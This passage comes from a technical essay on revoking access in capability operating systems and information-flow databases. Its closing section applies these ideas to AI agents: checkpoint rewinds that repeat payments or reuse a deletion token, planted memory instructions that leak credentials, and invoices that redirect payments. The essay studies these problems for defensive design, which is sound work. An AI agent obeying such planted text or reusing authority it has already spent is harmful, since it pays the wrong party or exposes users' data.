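Grasshopper, a later persistent operating system, kept the access rights with the object. In *Protection in Grasshopper*, Dearle, di Bona and colleagues describe a tree of "permission groups" attached to each object, and every capability refers to one of these groups. For example, a teacher can create a group for a class that needs an object for an assignment, with a separate group below it for each student. Deleting one student's group ends that student's access and revokes any copies of the capability the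 student has handed out. Deleting the class group when the assignment is due ends everyone's access.

### Access by another route

Disabling an intermediary closes only one route to the object. If C has also received a key from the payroll program, C can still read the ledger after A has cut off B. Redell wanted his system to behave this way, since A's quarrel with B is no reason to cancel access that somebody else granted. But an employer who dismisses C wants all of C's access to end. In the mailing-list thread *Access control use cases*, one participant argues that organizations usually want to revoke by identity, and rarely want to withdraw everything passed down a chain. To revoke by identity with intermediaries, the employer would have to find every route that leads to C.

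B may also obtain a direct key through the intermediary itself. For example, if the object behind the intermediary is a directory and B asks for a file, the directory may return a key to that file, which B can still use after A disables the intermediary. Rajunas and colleagues warn that "if exchange of keys is permitted, the connection cannot be severed", but add that an extra object that monitors the exchange is sometimes enough.

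In their 1999 slides on EROS, Shapiro, Smith and Farber describe a reference monitor that could do this job. It stands between a group of programs and the rest of the system and inserts forwarding objects where needed. For the directory, this would mean giving B a key to a new forwarding object in front of the file. But the monitor's code has to account for what each type of object does, so somebody has to extend it when the system gains a new type.

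### When a restart undoes a revocation

A revocation changes the system's state, so a crash can erase it like any other change. Suppose KeyKOS takes a checkpoint at 10:00, A disables the intermediary at 10:02, and the power fails at 10:03. The system restarts as it was at 10:00, with the ledger key back in the intermediary, so B and C can read the ledger again. This is an inference from the checkpoint design, not an incident the developers report.

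The harm depends on why A revoked the access. If A's program was acting on something already in its memory at 10:00, it will disable the intermediary again after the restart. But if a manager typed the command at 10:02, it is lost, like the bank customer's confirmed transfer, and the manager may no longer be in the office to retype it.

Destroyed objects also come back. If a node's count had risen from 7 to 8, it returns to 7, and the old keys match it again. They do not open the new owner's data, because the node's old contents return at the same time. Journaling could break this protection. If the new owner of a page had journaled it before the crash, the page would keep its newer contents, and an old key might open it unless the journal had also saved the new count.

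A could not make a revocation permanent at once by journaling the node from which it had removed the key, because journaling saved only pages. Instead, A could have had the intermediary check a page listing all withdrawn grants before forwarding a request. A would add B's grant to the list and journal the page. After a crash, the intermediary would have its ledger key back, but it would find B's grant on the list and refuse the request. Each grant would need a number that the system never reused, or the newer list might block an unrelated grant in the older, restored state.

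None of the sources describes such a scheme. It would also need a program to check the list, so it would not work with a bare link that the kernel follows by itself. The journaling facility existed, but Rajunas and colleagues report that no commercial application was using it at the time.

The system could instead wait for the next checkpoint before telling the manager that the access had ended. With the five-minute interval that Rajunas and colleagues give, the wait could last five minutes or slightly longer. During that time, B might already be cut off, but a crash could restore its access. With TreeSLS's millisecond checkpoints, the wait would be too short to notice.

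Restoring an old backup has the same effect over a longer period. If a disaster forced the operators of a KeyKOS system to load last month's checkpoint from tape, every key revoked since then would work again, including those of people who had since left. The system's records would also be a month old, so they would not show which keys had been revoked. The operators would need to keep a list of revocations outside the system and apply it before letting anyone back in.

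CapROS avoided this for keys to device drivers by raising the drivers' counts at every restart past the highest one saved at the last checkpoint. Doing the same for persistent objects would void every key to them, including those that should still work, so a system that resumes where it stopped could not use this method.

### The claim that capabilities are irrevocable

Despite these mechanisms, some researchers have held that capability systems cannot revoke access. Miller and colleagues call this the "Irrevocability Myth" and quote a 2001 paper by Chander, Dean and Mitchell, which calls revocation "infeasible" in systems where capabilities are unforgeable references. They agree that once Bob holds a capability, nobody else can take it from him. But if Alice gives Bob a capability that leads to an intermediary, she can later make that capability useless.

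They trace the mistake to comparing capabilities with physical keys. In that picture, people hold keys, but a door can't hold a key to another door. This leaves no place for an intermediary, so the only way to keep Bob out is to get his key back. In most real capability systems, an object can hold capabilities to other objects, which is all that an intermediary requires.

Miller and Shapiro make a related criticism of the formal proofs that capability systems cannot revoke access. The proofs were based only on the graph of who holds a capability to what. When Alice disables the intermediary, Bob's capability to it stays in the graph. In the terms they use elsewhere in the paper, Bob keeps his permission to call the intermediary but loses his authority over what lies behind it.

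The history also supports Miller and colleagues. Redell described the method in 1974, and they say the CAP-III system later implemented it. Cohen and Jefferson, in *Protection in the Hydra Operating System*, list revocation among the problems their kernel could solve. KeyKOS went further than Miller and colleagues claim, since destroying a node replaced the keys themselves.

In a 2015 reply to a discussion of Miller and colleagues, security researcher Peter Gutmann objected that one can "demolish" any myth by choosing the examples carefully and proposing solutions that need not work in practice. His objection does not support the claim that revocation is impossible, because a working intermediary is enough to disprove that claim. It is stronger as a doubt about everyday use. Rajunas and colleagues explain how to revoke access through an intermediary, but they do not say how often their customers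 did so or whether they remembered to set one up in time. Their warning about exchanging keys also shows how a grantor could set up an intermediary and still lose control.

A grantor must also know whom to cut off. A capability works for whoever holds it, so a request made through one does not identify the sender. In a 2009 message, Miller quoted a later paper of his that said capabilities cannot record whom to blame for an action, and called this the only criticism of them that nobody had refuted. The paper presented a protocol called Horton to answer it. If A creates a separate intermediary for each recipient, a request through B's intermediary must come from B or from someone to whom B gave access.

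Capability designers still recommend intermediaries. In the March 2026 discussion *Comparing capability systems* (Karp and Miller, 2026), Karp describes caretakers as an option for any capability system. However, A must set up the caretaker before granting access. Once A has handed out a direct key, the critics are right about that key, and A can stop its use only by destroying or renumbering the object for everyone.

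Even a well-prepared revocation affects only later requests. Redell notes that it leaves the keys as they would have been if A had granted less from the start, but cannot undo what anyone did with them in the meantime. If B copied a supplier's account number from the ledger into a page of its own on Monday, B still has the number after A disables the intermediary on Tuesday, and can send it to any program it can reach.

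## How did information-flow databases store labeled rows, and who could remove a label?

Disabling B's key to the ledger did not restrict the account number that B had already copied. An information-flow database attaches the restriction to the data, so it also covers copies. Every row has a label. A program that reads a row has to accept its label, and anything the program writes afterwards is at least as restricted. B could still copy the account number into its own table, but users excluded by the label could not read it there.

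Someone needs the authority to remove labels. If labels could only accumulate, a clinic could never send a test result to a patient's insurer. People can pass this authority on to others, as they can a key in KeyKOS, and its owner may later want to revoke it.

### Two rows with one key

Early labeled databases served armed forces, intelligence agencies and other government bodies. In these "multilevel" databases, every piece of data had a classification and every user a clearance, and users saw only the data their clearance covered. In *Views for Multilevel Database Security* (1987), Denning, Akl and colleagues proposed using views, which are stored queries that define a set of data, to label incoming data. For example, one view could classify every flight that carries weapons, so the clerk entering a flight would not have to choose its label. Several of the same researchers published the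 SeaView security model in 1990.

Leaving a secret row out of query results does not fully hide it. A report by the US government's National Computer Security Center (NCSC) gives the example of a table of flights with an origin, a destination and a cargo. The flight number is the table's primary key, so no two rows may share it. Suppose the table already contains a secret flight 101, and a clerk without clearance tries to add a flight with the same number. The clerk can't see the existing row, but if the database refuses the new one, the clerk learns that a secret flight exists. If the database overwrites the secret row instead, it destroys data that somebody needs.

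The remaining choice is to keep both rows, which database researchers call polyinstantiation:

| Flight | Destination | Cargo | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Rome | spare parts | Unclassified |
| 101 | Oslo | missiles | Secret |

The clerk sees only the flight to Rome. An officer with clearance sees both rows and must work out whether the Rome row is a mistake, a different flight or a deliberate cover story. The label becomes part of what identifies a row, so the database can still reject a second unclassified row for flight 101. The reverse case is easier. If an officer tries to add a secret flight whose number an unclassified flight already uses, the database can safely refuse, because the officer is allowed to see both. Researchers later disagreed about how to define polyinstantiation and how updates should treat the paired rows, and some looked for ways to restrict or avoid it.

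Ordinary commercial databases never closed this leak. In *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control*, Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin tested an attack that exploits it on IBM DB2, Oracle Database, PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQL Server and Firebird, and it worked on all six. The attacker may read a general table of users and may add rows to a second table, but may not read that second table. To find out whether Bob is in the second table, the attacker looks up his identifier in the first and tries to insert it into the second. A duplicate-key error means Bob is already there.

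### Labels on rows and on programs

Schultz and Liskov (2013), in *IFDB*, added labels to the kind of database used behind a website. Schultz (2012) explains why they thought this was necessary in his doctoral thesis, *Decentralized information flow control for databases*. Such a database holds records about many people but has no practical tools for keeping one person's records from another, so the application has to do it. One forgotten check in the application can show a patient somebody else's records.

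IFDB uses decentralized information flow control, which lets users restrict their own data and decide who may make exceptions. In a military system, a central office decides what is secret and who has clearance. One simple way to represent a label is as a set of tags, each standing for one person's or group's interest in the data. Data may flow from one label to another if the second contains every tag in the first. When a program combines data from two rows, the result gets the tags of both.

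Some commercial databases also compare labels. HCL Software's *How security labels control access* describes a feature that compares a user's label with the data's label whenever the user tries to access a protected table. The comparison depends on what the user is trying to do and on the types of component in the labels. In an information-flow system, the program also has a label, which changes to reflect what the program has read.

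Buiras, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Decentralized Information Flow Control with the LIO library*, explain the basic rules of their system, LIO, with the example of a text editor and a file. The editor may read the file if the file's label may flow to the editor's. It may write the file only if each label may flow to the other, because a write can also reveal something about the file to the editor. Unless the editor has special authority, the two labels must therefore be equivalent. When a program reads data more restricted than its current label allows, LIO raises the program's label to the join of its current label and the data's label. Each program also has a clearance, which is an upper limit on its label.

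These rules hold even if the program is faulty. Buiras and colleagues give the example of a desktop search tool that reads a file whose label can't flow to the internet. To read the file, the tool must have a label at least as restrictive as the file's. That label can't flow to the internet either, so the tool can't send the contents out, and nobody has to inspect its code to be sure of this.

If a program's label rose with every row the database examined, searching a table of 10,000 patients could leave the program with 10,000 tags and unable to show anyone the result. IFDB avoids this with a model called Query by Label, which Schultz describes as a way for an application to set limits on the confidentiality and integrity of the data it obtains. The application thus states in advance how restricted its data may be.

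Consider a clinic's appointment table:

| Time | Patient | Reason | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Ahmed | asthma | {ahmed} |
| 9:30 | Berg | diabetes | {berg} |
| 10:00 | none | free | { } |

Suppose a program's label limits which rows its queries can return, and the program runs `SELECT * FROM appointments`, which requests every row in the table. If the label is empty, the database returns only the free slot at 10:00. If the label is {ahmed}, it returns the 9:00 and 10:00 rows. Berg's row is missing both times because neither label contains the tag berg. If a programmer forgot to add a condition selecting only the current patient's appointments, the website would still not show Ahmed anything about Berg.

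The program also gets no error message, since an error would reveal that hidden rows exist. A count of the appointments therefore returns 1 under the empty label and 2 under {ahmed}, although the table has three rows. Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin distinguish access controls that silently change a query's result from those that either answer the query in full or reject it. Filtering by label silently changes the result, so a programmer who forgets about the label can mistake part of a table for the whole.

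Labels also apply to writes. After the program with the label {ahmed} has read Ahmed's row, anything it writes might depend on his asthma. If it adds a follow-up appointment at 11:00, the new row gets the label {ahmed}. It can't change the public row for 10:00 from "free" to "booked", because anyone reading that row could then learn something from Ahmed's record.

### What constraints and transactions give away

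Databases enforce integrity constraints (unrelated to integrity labels), such as the rule that a key must be unique. These constraints apply to every row, including rows the current program isn't allowed to see, so they can act as covert channels, which pass information through a mechanism meant for something else. Schultz and Liskov list transactions and integrity constraints among the main difficulties of adding labels to databases.

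The uniqueness rule causes a problem for the clinic's appointment times. Suppose the time is the table's primary key, and a receptionist's program with an empty label tries to book a new patient at 9:00 because it can't see Ahmed's appointment. The database can refuse the booking, which reveals that somebody has an appointment then, or accept it, which keeps the secret but double-books the clinic's only doctor. An air force may accept an invented flight in its records, but the clinic can't accept a double booking. It has to reveal that 9:00 is taken, which requires authority to remove part of the restriction on Ahmed's appointment.

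A foreign key, a column whose values must match a key in another table, can reveal that hidden rows exist when a program inserts or deletes data. Suppose each prescription must name a patient from a list of patients. If a public program can add a prescription for Berg only when Berg is on the list, a successful insert confirms that he is a patient, even if his row is hidden. If the program cannot delete Dr. Lind's entry because hidden prescriptions refer to it, the refusal reveals that those prescriptions exist.

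Another NCSC report works through such cases with tables of starships. In one case, a reference and the key it points to must have the same classification. Anyone who can see one can then see the other, so a refusal reveals nothing new. But under this rule, Ahmed's confidential prescription could not refer to a public list of doctors. A more flexible rule would permit references across labels if whoever creates one has the authority to disclose the information it reveals. The report also examines what should happen to the references when somebody renames a starship from "Enterprise" to "USS Enterprise". The database can update them to match or set them to null. Either way, someone making a public change can alter a row they can't see, which can damage the row's contents without leaking them.

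Transactions create a subtler leak, a version of Denning's implicit flow. A transaction is a group of changes that the database commits or cancels as a whole. Suppose a program with an empty label opens a transaction and inserts a public row containing only the word "yes". It then adds the tag berg to its label, reads Berg's appointment, and cancels the transaction unless the reason is diabetes. Each step obeys the rules, because the program had read nothing secret when it inserted the row. Yet anyone who later finds the row learns that Berg's appointment was for diabetes.

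The database can prevent this leak by checking the labels again at commit. By then the program's label is {berg}, so it may not write a public row, and the commit fails whatever Berg's diagnosis is. A programmer who needs a public row can commit it first and read Berg's appointment in a second transaction.

### Who may remove a label

Ahmed should be able to tell his employer that he has asthma, so the rules need an exception for people who release their own data. Buiras and colleagues call the authority to make such an exception a privilege. A program with Ahmed's privilege can ignore his restriction. If a document mixes his data with Berg's, the privilege removes only Ahmed's restriction, and Berg's still applies.

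LIO represents a privilege as an object that a program holds. Only trusted code can create one from scratch, so ordinary code can't forge it, just as a KeyKOS program could not write its own key. The holder can derive a weaker privilege and pass that on. In an example from Buiras and colleagues, a rock-paper-scissors server runs code from strangers who want to improve or translate the game. Each player's move has a label that lets either that player or the server release it. The main server program holds the server's privilege and gives each player's code a weaker one. The code for player 1 therefore can't see player 2's move before choosing its own, but the server can compare both moves and announce the winner.

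Labels of this kind are logical formulas, which can express more than sets of tags. The label on player 1's move is "player 1 or server", and the label on player 2's is "player 2 or server". A result that depends on both moves has to satisfy both conditions, which simplifies to "server, or player 1 and player 2 together", so one player alone can't release it. A clinic that labeled its patients' records the same way could publish an average over all of them on its own authority, and no single patient could release the others' data.

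Other systems keep authority in a central record. *Abstractions for Usable Information Flow Control in Aeolus*, by Cheng, Ports and colleagues, describes a platform for distributed applications. The platform, which Schultz and Liskov also worked on, uses what Cheng and colleagues call a standard scheme based on principals. A principal is a person, group or program in whose name a system records authority. Ahmed can delegate authority over his tag to Dr. Lind, and the system records the delegation. When Lind's program tries to remove the tag, the system looks for a chain of delegations that leads back to Ahmed.

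Giving every program that needs a little information the authority to remove tags would undo much of the protection. A declassifying view is a stored query with the authority to remove particular tags from its own results, so the programs that use it don't need that authority. The clinic could define a view that lists the times of all appointments but leaves out the patients and reasons. The receptionist's program could then read that 9:00 and 9:30 are taken and avoid double-booking, without gaining any authority over the patients' tags.

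A stored procedure, which is a small program kept inside the database, can do the same but check a condition first, such as releasing the number of diabetic patients only if there are at least 20. But a caller who asks just before and just after Berg registers can still compare the two counts to infer whether Berg is diabetic. Whoever writes the view or procedure has to anticipate this, because once the tags are gone, the database treats the output as public.

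The database must also check who creates a view. In another attack from Guarnieri and colleagues, a user has permission to read a table but not to share it. The user creates a view of the whole table and grants a second user access to the view. PostgreSQL permitted this because its users could grant any read permission on views they owned. A labeled database would have the same gap if it let people give a view authority they did not hold. Schultz and Liskov built IFDB by modifying PostgreSQL, so they started with its ordinary rules for views.

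Somebody also has to decide what label each row gets. Buiras and colleagues show how GitStar, a site similar to GitHub, uses a short policy to compute labels from the data. For example, Alice's entry names Bob and Joe as her friends, so the policy gives her email address a label that lets Alice, Bob, Joe and one particular application read it. This label covers a single field rather than the whole row, and everyone may read the rest of the entry. Developers can write new applications without asking whoever wrote the policy, because the labels apply to any code they write.

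### What withdrawing a delegation changes

Suppose Ahmed moves to another clinic and withdraws the authority over his tag that he had given to Dr. Lind. Lind's programs can then no longer release anything with the tag ahmed. If Lind had copied Ahmed's diagnosis into a research table, the copy still has the tag, and Lind can no longer remove it. The owner of a KeyKOS ledger had no such control over text that somebody had already read from it.

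The withdrawal does not necessarily stop Lind's programs from reading Ahmed's record. In LIO, a program may read data it has no authority to release, as long as its clearance is high enough. It must then keep any information from that data inside the labeled system. To stop Lind's programs from reading the record, somebody has to lower their clearance.

Data that Lind released before the withdrawal stays released. If Lind removed the tag from a referral letter and sent the letter to a hospital, the hospital's copy stays untagged after the withdrawal. Even a copy in the clinic's own database stays public unless somebody finds it and restores the label. The withdrawal changes who may remove the tag in future, but the database can't use it to identify earlier removals that Ahmed would now regret.

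Delegations can also form chains, as when Lind passes the authority on to a secretary. SQL, the standard language for database queries, has a form of revocation that cascades, so that withdrawing a permission also withdraws every permission that depends on it. In practice, databases have sometimes missed part of the chain. Guarnieri and colleagues demonstrate this with ordinary read permissions. In the clinic's terms, their attack runs as follows:

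1. The manager lets Lind read a table and share it with others.
2. Lind creates a view of the table and lets the secretary read the view.
3. The manager revokes Lind's permission. The secretary can no longer read the view, because its owner, Lind, can no longer read the table.
4. Later, the manager lets Lind read the table again, but not share it.
5. The secretary can read the view again.

The revocation in step 3 stopped Lind's grant to the secretary from working but did not remove it. The grant took effect again when Lind regained access, even though Lind no longer had the right to share anything. In the meantime, testing the secretary's access would have made the revocation look complete. DB2, PostgreSQL, MySQL and Firebird allowed this. Oracle prevented it, and SQL Server lacked the features that the attack needs.

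A privilege in LIO is harder to withdraw because it is an object that a program holds rather than an entry in a list. Buiras and colleagues describe how to create and weaken privileges but give no operation for revoking them. To be able to revoke a privilege, the grantor has to set up an intermediary beforehand, as with Redell's keys, such as a procedure that holds the privilege and checks each request.

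### Integrity labels

In Schultz's account, the limits that an application sets through Query by Label can cover integrity as well as confidentiality. A dose calculator, for example, could require data written only by a doctor. Its results would then omit a weight that the patient typed into a web form, just as Ahmed's results omitted Berg's appointment.

An LIO label has two parts, the first restricting who may read the data and the second restricting who may write it. If a summary draws on both a doctor's note and a patient's form, it does not count as the doctor's alone unless the doctor endorses it.

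An integrity label records who vouched for the data, not whether the data is correct. If a doctor enters ten milligrams instead of one, the row has the doctor's label and passes every check. Schultz and Liskov motivate IFDB by pointing to the sensitive databases that attackers breach every year because of application bugs, which is a confidentiality problem. Their results therefore support using IFDB against leaks more directly than against false data.

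### What IFDB found and what it cost

Schultz and Liskov extended PHP and Python, two common environments for web applications, so that labels would also apply to data after it left the database. They then adapted two existing web applications to IFDB, which caught several security bugs in them and prevented information leaks. Nobody had planted the bugs for the test, so this is good evidence that the checks work on real software. Schultz also concludes from the case studies that developers find IFDB easy to use, but the evidence for that is weaker because IFDB's own developers adapted the applications.

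Checking labels slowed IFDB very little. With one real web application, it handled as many requests as unmodified PostgreSQL. On a benchmark based on TPC-C, a standard test for databases that process many small transactions, its throughput was about 1 percent lower. The check compares two short labels for each row, which is little work next to finding the row. These figures don't include the time people spend deciding which tags to use, which views may remove them and who should have authority over them.

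### Leaks between the program and the database

The database stores a label for each row, but a conventional program discards the label once the data is in a variable. The database also can't determine from a query alone why the program sent it. IFDB dealt with this by extending the programming environment, and later systems tried other ways of connecting the program and the database.

Jacqueline, a Python web framework from 2016, stores alternative versions of a value for different viewers. Its design, described by Yang, Hance and colleagues in *Precise, dynamic information flow for database-backed applications*, separates the privacy policy from both the application's code and its database queries. A party's location could be stored as "Berg's house" for guests and "private address" for everyone else. The programmer writes ordinary code that uses the location, and the framework computes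 with both versions, then chooses one once the viewer is known. Polyinstantiation also keeps two versions of a fact, but they result from a collision between two users, whereas Jacqueline creates them deliberately from one policy.

Jacqueline works with existing relational databases, and in its published evaluation it needed less policy code and scaled to realistic applications. An accompanying proof shows that hidden data can't affect what an unauthorized viewer sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof covers a small core language that models the application and its database together. Real databases have features outside this model, including some that act without an explicit instruction from the program.

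In 2019, Guarnieri, Balliu and colleagues showed in *Information-Flow Control for Database-backed Applications* how one such feature can defeat a monitor that does not account for it. In their example, a social network lets people read only their friends' book reviews. Alice is friends with Bob and Carl, who are not friends with each other. Carl gives *War and Peace* a 10, and Alice reads his review and likes it. Bob then looks at a public table of statistics about his friends. The policy allows all of these actions.

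Now the administrator adds a trigger, a procedure that the database runs automatically after certain changes. Whenever someone likes a review, the trigger copies the review's score into the public statistics as the last score that person liked. When Alice likes Carl's review, the trigger copies his score of 10 into a table that Bob can read. The program is unchanged and each of its commands is still permitted, but Bob learns the score of a review he isn't allowed to read. A monitor that follows only the program's own commands misses this flow. According to the paper, existing monitors, including one that computes with several versions of a value, did not support triggers or policies that change while the program runs.

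Their own monitor, DAISY, generates code that imitates each trigger and tracks the flow of information through that code too. When Alice reads the review, DAISY records that the variable holding it depends on Carl's reviews of *War and Peace*. It stores this dependency as a logical description of the rows, so it does not need to list them. When the trigger tries to copy the score, DAISY stops the program because the public statistics may not contain anything from those rows. They tested DAISY on a social network, a grading system, a calendar and a conference manager, and measured an overhead of 5 to 10 percent. Their proof that it catches such leaks covers only triggers that do not set off other triggers.

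Row labels would have prevented this leak only if the trigger had run with the label that Alice's program acquired by reading Carl's review. The database would then have blocked it from writing to a public row. But the trigger in the example runs with the administrator's privileges. If those include authority to remove Carl's tag, the trigger is in effect a declassifying procedure and the label rules allow the leak, even though the administrator wrote the trigger only to keep statistics up to date.

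A trigger that runs with the privileges of the user who fires it is no safer. In another attack by Guarnieri and colleagues, a user who is not allowed to access a table creates a trigger that deletes the table's contents, and attaches it to a second table. When a colleague with more authority next adds a row to the second table, the trigger runs with the colleague's privileges and empties the first. PostgreSQL, SQL Server and Firebird all permitted this confused deputy attack.

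Some policies don't fit a single label. *Disjunctive Policies for Database-Backed Programs* (2023) deals with rules under which a result may depend on either of two pieces of information but not on both. It reports that earlier systems either could not enforce such rules or relied on rough approximations that rejected safe programs. Suppose a researcher may see a patient's birth date or postcode, but not both, because the combination could identify the patient. A program that looks up the birth date in some cases and the postcode in others obeys the rule. An analysis that joins the labels of everything the program might read treats the program as using both. The paper instead analyzes each path through the program separately.

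### Labels in a system that survives restarts

IFDB stored labels on disk with their rows, so the labels survived a restart. When an ordinary web program that queried the database restarted, it lost both its memory and any label it had acquired. It could safely start again with an empty label because its memory no longer held any labeled data.

A system like KeyKOS restores a running program with its memory intact after a power failure. If a program that had read Berg's diagnosis came back without its label, it could publish the diagnosis. A persistent system with labels therefore has to save each running program's label in the same checkpoint as its memory. HiStar, an operating system that Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer, Kohler and Mazières presented in 2006, combined information-flow labels with a persistent single-level store.

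A restart from an older checkpoint could also bring back a delegation that Ahmed had since withdrawn, just as it could bring back a revoked key in KeyKOS.

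## Can an agent keep its authority in text?

KeyKOS could restore a program's authority after a power failure because it saved the program, its data and its keys at the same instant. An agent's state is split across several stores, and restarting the agent or rewinding it to an earlier point changes only some of them.

| Part of the agent | Where it usually is | Effect of a restart or rewind |
|---|---|---|
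| Model weights | A file that many agents share, often on a provider's computers | The same weights load again, unless the provider has changed the model |
| Conversation log | The agent framework's checkpoint | Returns to the chosen point |
| Memory store | A separate database | Usually stays as it is, including notes written after that point |
| Tool credentials | The trusted runtime's settings, or a service for storing secrets | The current credentials load, which may differ from the earlier ones |
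| Outside services | The bank, the mail provider, the supplier | None |

A conversation does not change the model's weights, so they contain nothing about Monday's invoice. If an operator rewinds Tuesday's conversation to the morning, the memory store may still hold a note from the afternoon, and the rewind will not reverse any payment the bank has made.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) examined 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. In its main example, an agent generates a reference number and transfers $500 to Bob. The agent then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt, and the service's malformed reply crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent pays again under a new reference number. The bank uses these numbers to detect duplicates, so it accepts both transfers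 and Bob receives $1,000.

Cox's payment order went wrong in a similar way, but the usual remedy fails with a language model. Banks can catch a repeated request by its number because a conventional program sends the same request when it retries. A language model writes the request again, and rounding differences in the processors can change what it writes even with random sampling turned off. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank and the coding agent Claude Code, running on the Qwen3-32B model. All 10 restores from a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, and none of the 10 runs without checkpoints did.

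A rewind can also restore authority the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a token good for one deletion. After the agent uses it, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to the moment it received the token and tells it to delete another customer's data. When the simulated service checked only the token's signature, both attempts succeeded. When it kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt. Two attempts is a small sample, but the result follows from the design because using a token does not change its signature.

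A KeyKOS restart would have restored the token, the list and the deleted data together, so they would have been consistent. With an agent, the list protects the second customer because the rewind does not change the list.

The meaning of text in a checkpoint can also change. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) counts 1,357 "semantic references" in saved agent state, expressions whose meaning depends on something outside the checkpoint. "The latest invoice" would be one, since it may refer to a different invoice after the restart. An EROS key, by contrast, either led to the same object or stopped working. The paper recommends that frameworks keep durable records of the agent's external actions, because saving checkpoints in the right order is not enough.

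### A statement, a secret and a reference

Three notes in an agent's memory might all seem to let it pay Acme:

- "The user has approved payments to Acme."
- "Bank access token: 7f3a90…"
- "To pay Acme, use payee-17."

The first note is only a statement that the user approved the payments. It may be true, but anyone who can get text into the store can write the same sentence. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that authorization depends on the setting in which an agent runs and cannot be a property of text. If the model or a filter decides from the wording alone whether a passage is a genuine instruction, an attacker can imitate the wording. They present this as a theorem but only sketch the proof. The theorem rules out a guarantee that such checks will catch every attack, but they accept that trained defenses may still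 stop many.

The access token does grant authority, because the bank accepts it from whoever presents it. Amoeba, a distributed operating system that Andrew Tanenbaum and colleagues developed in Amsterdam in the 1980s, used secret bits in this way for all its capabilities. An Amoeba capability named a server, an object and a set of rights, and ended with a 48-bit check number. Programs kept it in ordinary memory and sent it in ordinary messages. Only about one in 280 trillion possible check numbers was correct, so guessing one was impractical. Researchers call such capabilities sparse or password capabilities.

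Amoeba could revoke capabilities without finding the copies. The server changed the secret number it kept for an object, and every existing capability for that object failed the check, much as old EROS keys failed when the allocation count rose. Until then, anyone who saw a capability's bits could use it. A token stored in an agent's memory can leak in many ways, because the model may quote it in a summary, include it in a web search, or follow a planted instruction to reveal it. The token also usually grants more access than an Amoeba capability, which covered one object. A bank token, for example, may cover every payment the user can make.

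"Payee-17" grants no authority by itself, and works only if the trusted runtime has an entry under that name for this particular agent. KeyKOS programs used their keys in much the same way. Rajunas and colleagues explain that a program never handled a key directly but gave the kernel the number of the slot that held it. Another program that learned the number 5 could use it only to refer to its own slot 5. The note about payee-17 is like the slot number, and the runtime's entry is like the key.

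### How KeyKOS tested a program it did not trust

Some capability machines marked each piece of memory that held a capability. KeyKOS ran on standard mainframes without such marks, so it kept keys out of data pages. This separation also let the system find every key a program held, which made it possible to test whether an unfamiliar program could leak data.

Rajunas and colleagues describe two people who do not trust each other. One has written an algorithm and wants to let others use it without copying it. The other has data to process and does not want the algorithm's owner to see them. KeyKOS provided an object called a factory for this purpose, which produced running copies of a program. Hardy (1986), in *Computer security system*, patented it. The exchange worked as follows:

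1. The algorithm's owner installs the program in a factory, together with the keys it needs, and seals the factory. From then on, the owner holds only a "requestor key", which lets its holder order a copy of the program.
2. The data's owner receives a requestor key too and passes it to a factory of their own, which checks the keys in the sealed one.
3. Keys that only allow reading pass the check. A key that could carry information out is a "hole", and the factory fails unless the data's owner has agreed to that hole.
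4. If the factory passes, the data's owner orders a copy of the program, supplies the storage for it, and gives it the data.

KeyKOS had "sense keys", which weakened every key that a program fetched through them. Without that weakening, a program with a read-only key to the top of a tree of nodes could have used it to fetch a more powerful key from further down.

In the paper's example of a dishonest factory, the program holds a key to its owner's space bank, so it could obtain storage there and copy the data into it. The test finds this key, so the data's owner never orders a copy of the program. Nobody has to read the program's instructions, because a malicious program with no key leading out has nowhere to send the data. Rajunas and colleagues admit one exception, which is that programs sharing a page might signal to each other through timing, since a page already in memory is faster to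 read. Miller and colleagues later listed the belief that capability systems cannot confine a program as one of the myths about these systems.

The test would have failed in Amoeba. A dishonest program could have kept the capability for its owner's mailbox among its ordinary data, where an inspector would have seen only numbers. Any program could send a message to a server whose address it knew, so the program would have needed only those numbers to use the mailbox.

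KeyKOS also accepted a secret string in one place. Hardy notes that a user who knew a password could connect a terminal to an object created for that user. But a confined program could have used a password in its data only if it also held a key to something that accepted passwords, and the test would have found that key.

An agent with a general web tool is closer to the Amoeba program. The tool accepts any address, so a single line in memory can determine where the agent sends data, as happened in the SpAIware attack on ChatGPT. Searching the memory for dangerous lines can't replace the factory test, because a sentence that looks harmless now may have a different effect in a later context. The agent's list of tools can be checked, but an agent that can read private mail and fetch any web address would fail that check.

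### The billing file and the account number

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, about eleven years earlier. A compiler installed in a directory called SYSX let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the administrators gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory. A user then named SYSX's billing file as the debugging output file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

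Hardy considers several fixes. The compiler could reject names in SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could reject only the name of the billing file, but the directory contained other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever the list of them changed. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose whether to act on the user's authority or its own. This worked until some applications needed more than two kinds of authority. When Hardy last wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

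Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority and no way to keep them apart. The user supplied the file's name, and the administrators had granted the permission to write to it. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it. The blog Habitat Chronicles (2017) quotes Hardy's summary of the principle, "don't separate designation from authority".

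The remembered account number identifies the payee but carries no authority to pay. That authority comes from the user's bank credential, which works for any account. The obvious repairs fail in the same way as the compiler's. The runtime could refuse known fraudulent account numbers, but a new one would not be on the list. It could refuse every number that came from an email, but that would also block legitimate invoices.

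Under Hardy's solution, the user would give the agent something that both identifies Acme's account and permits payment to it. The attacker could still write an account number in the invoice, but that number wouldn't permit the agent to pay the account. However, someone would first have to link Acme to the right account. The compiler's user knew which file should receive the output, but an agent's user may not remember a supplier's account number.

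### What CaMeL calls a capability

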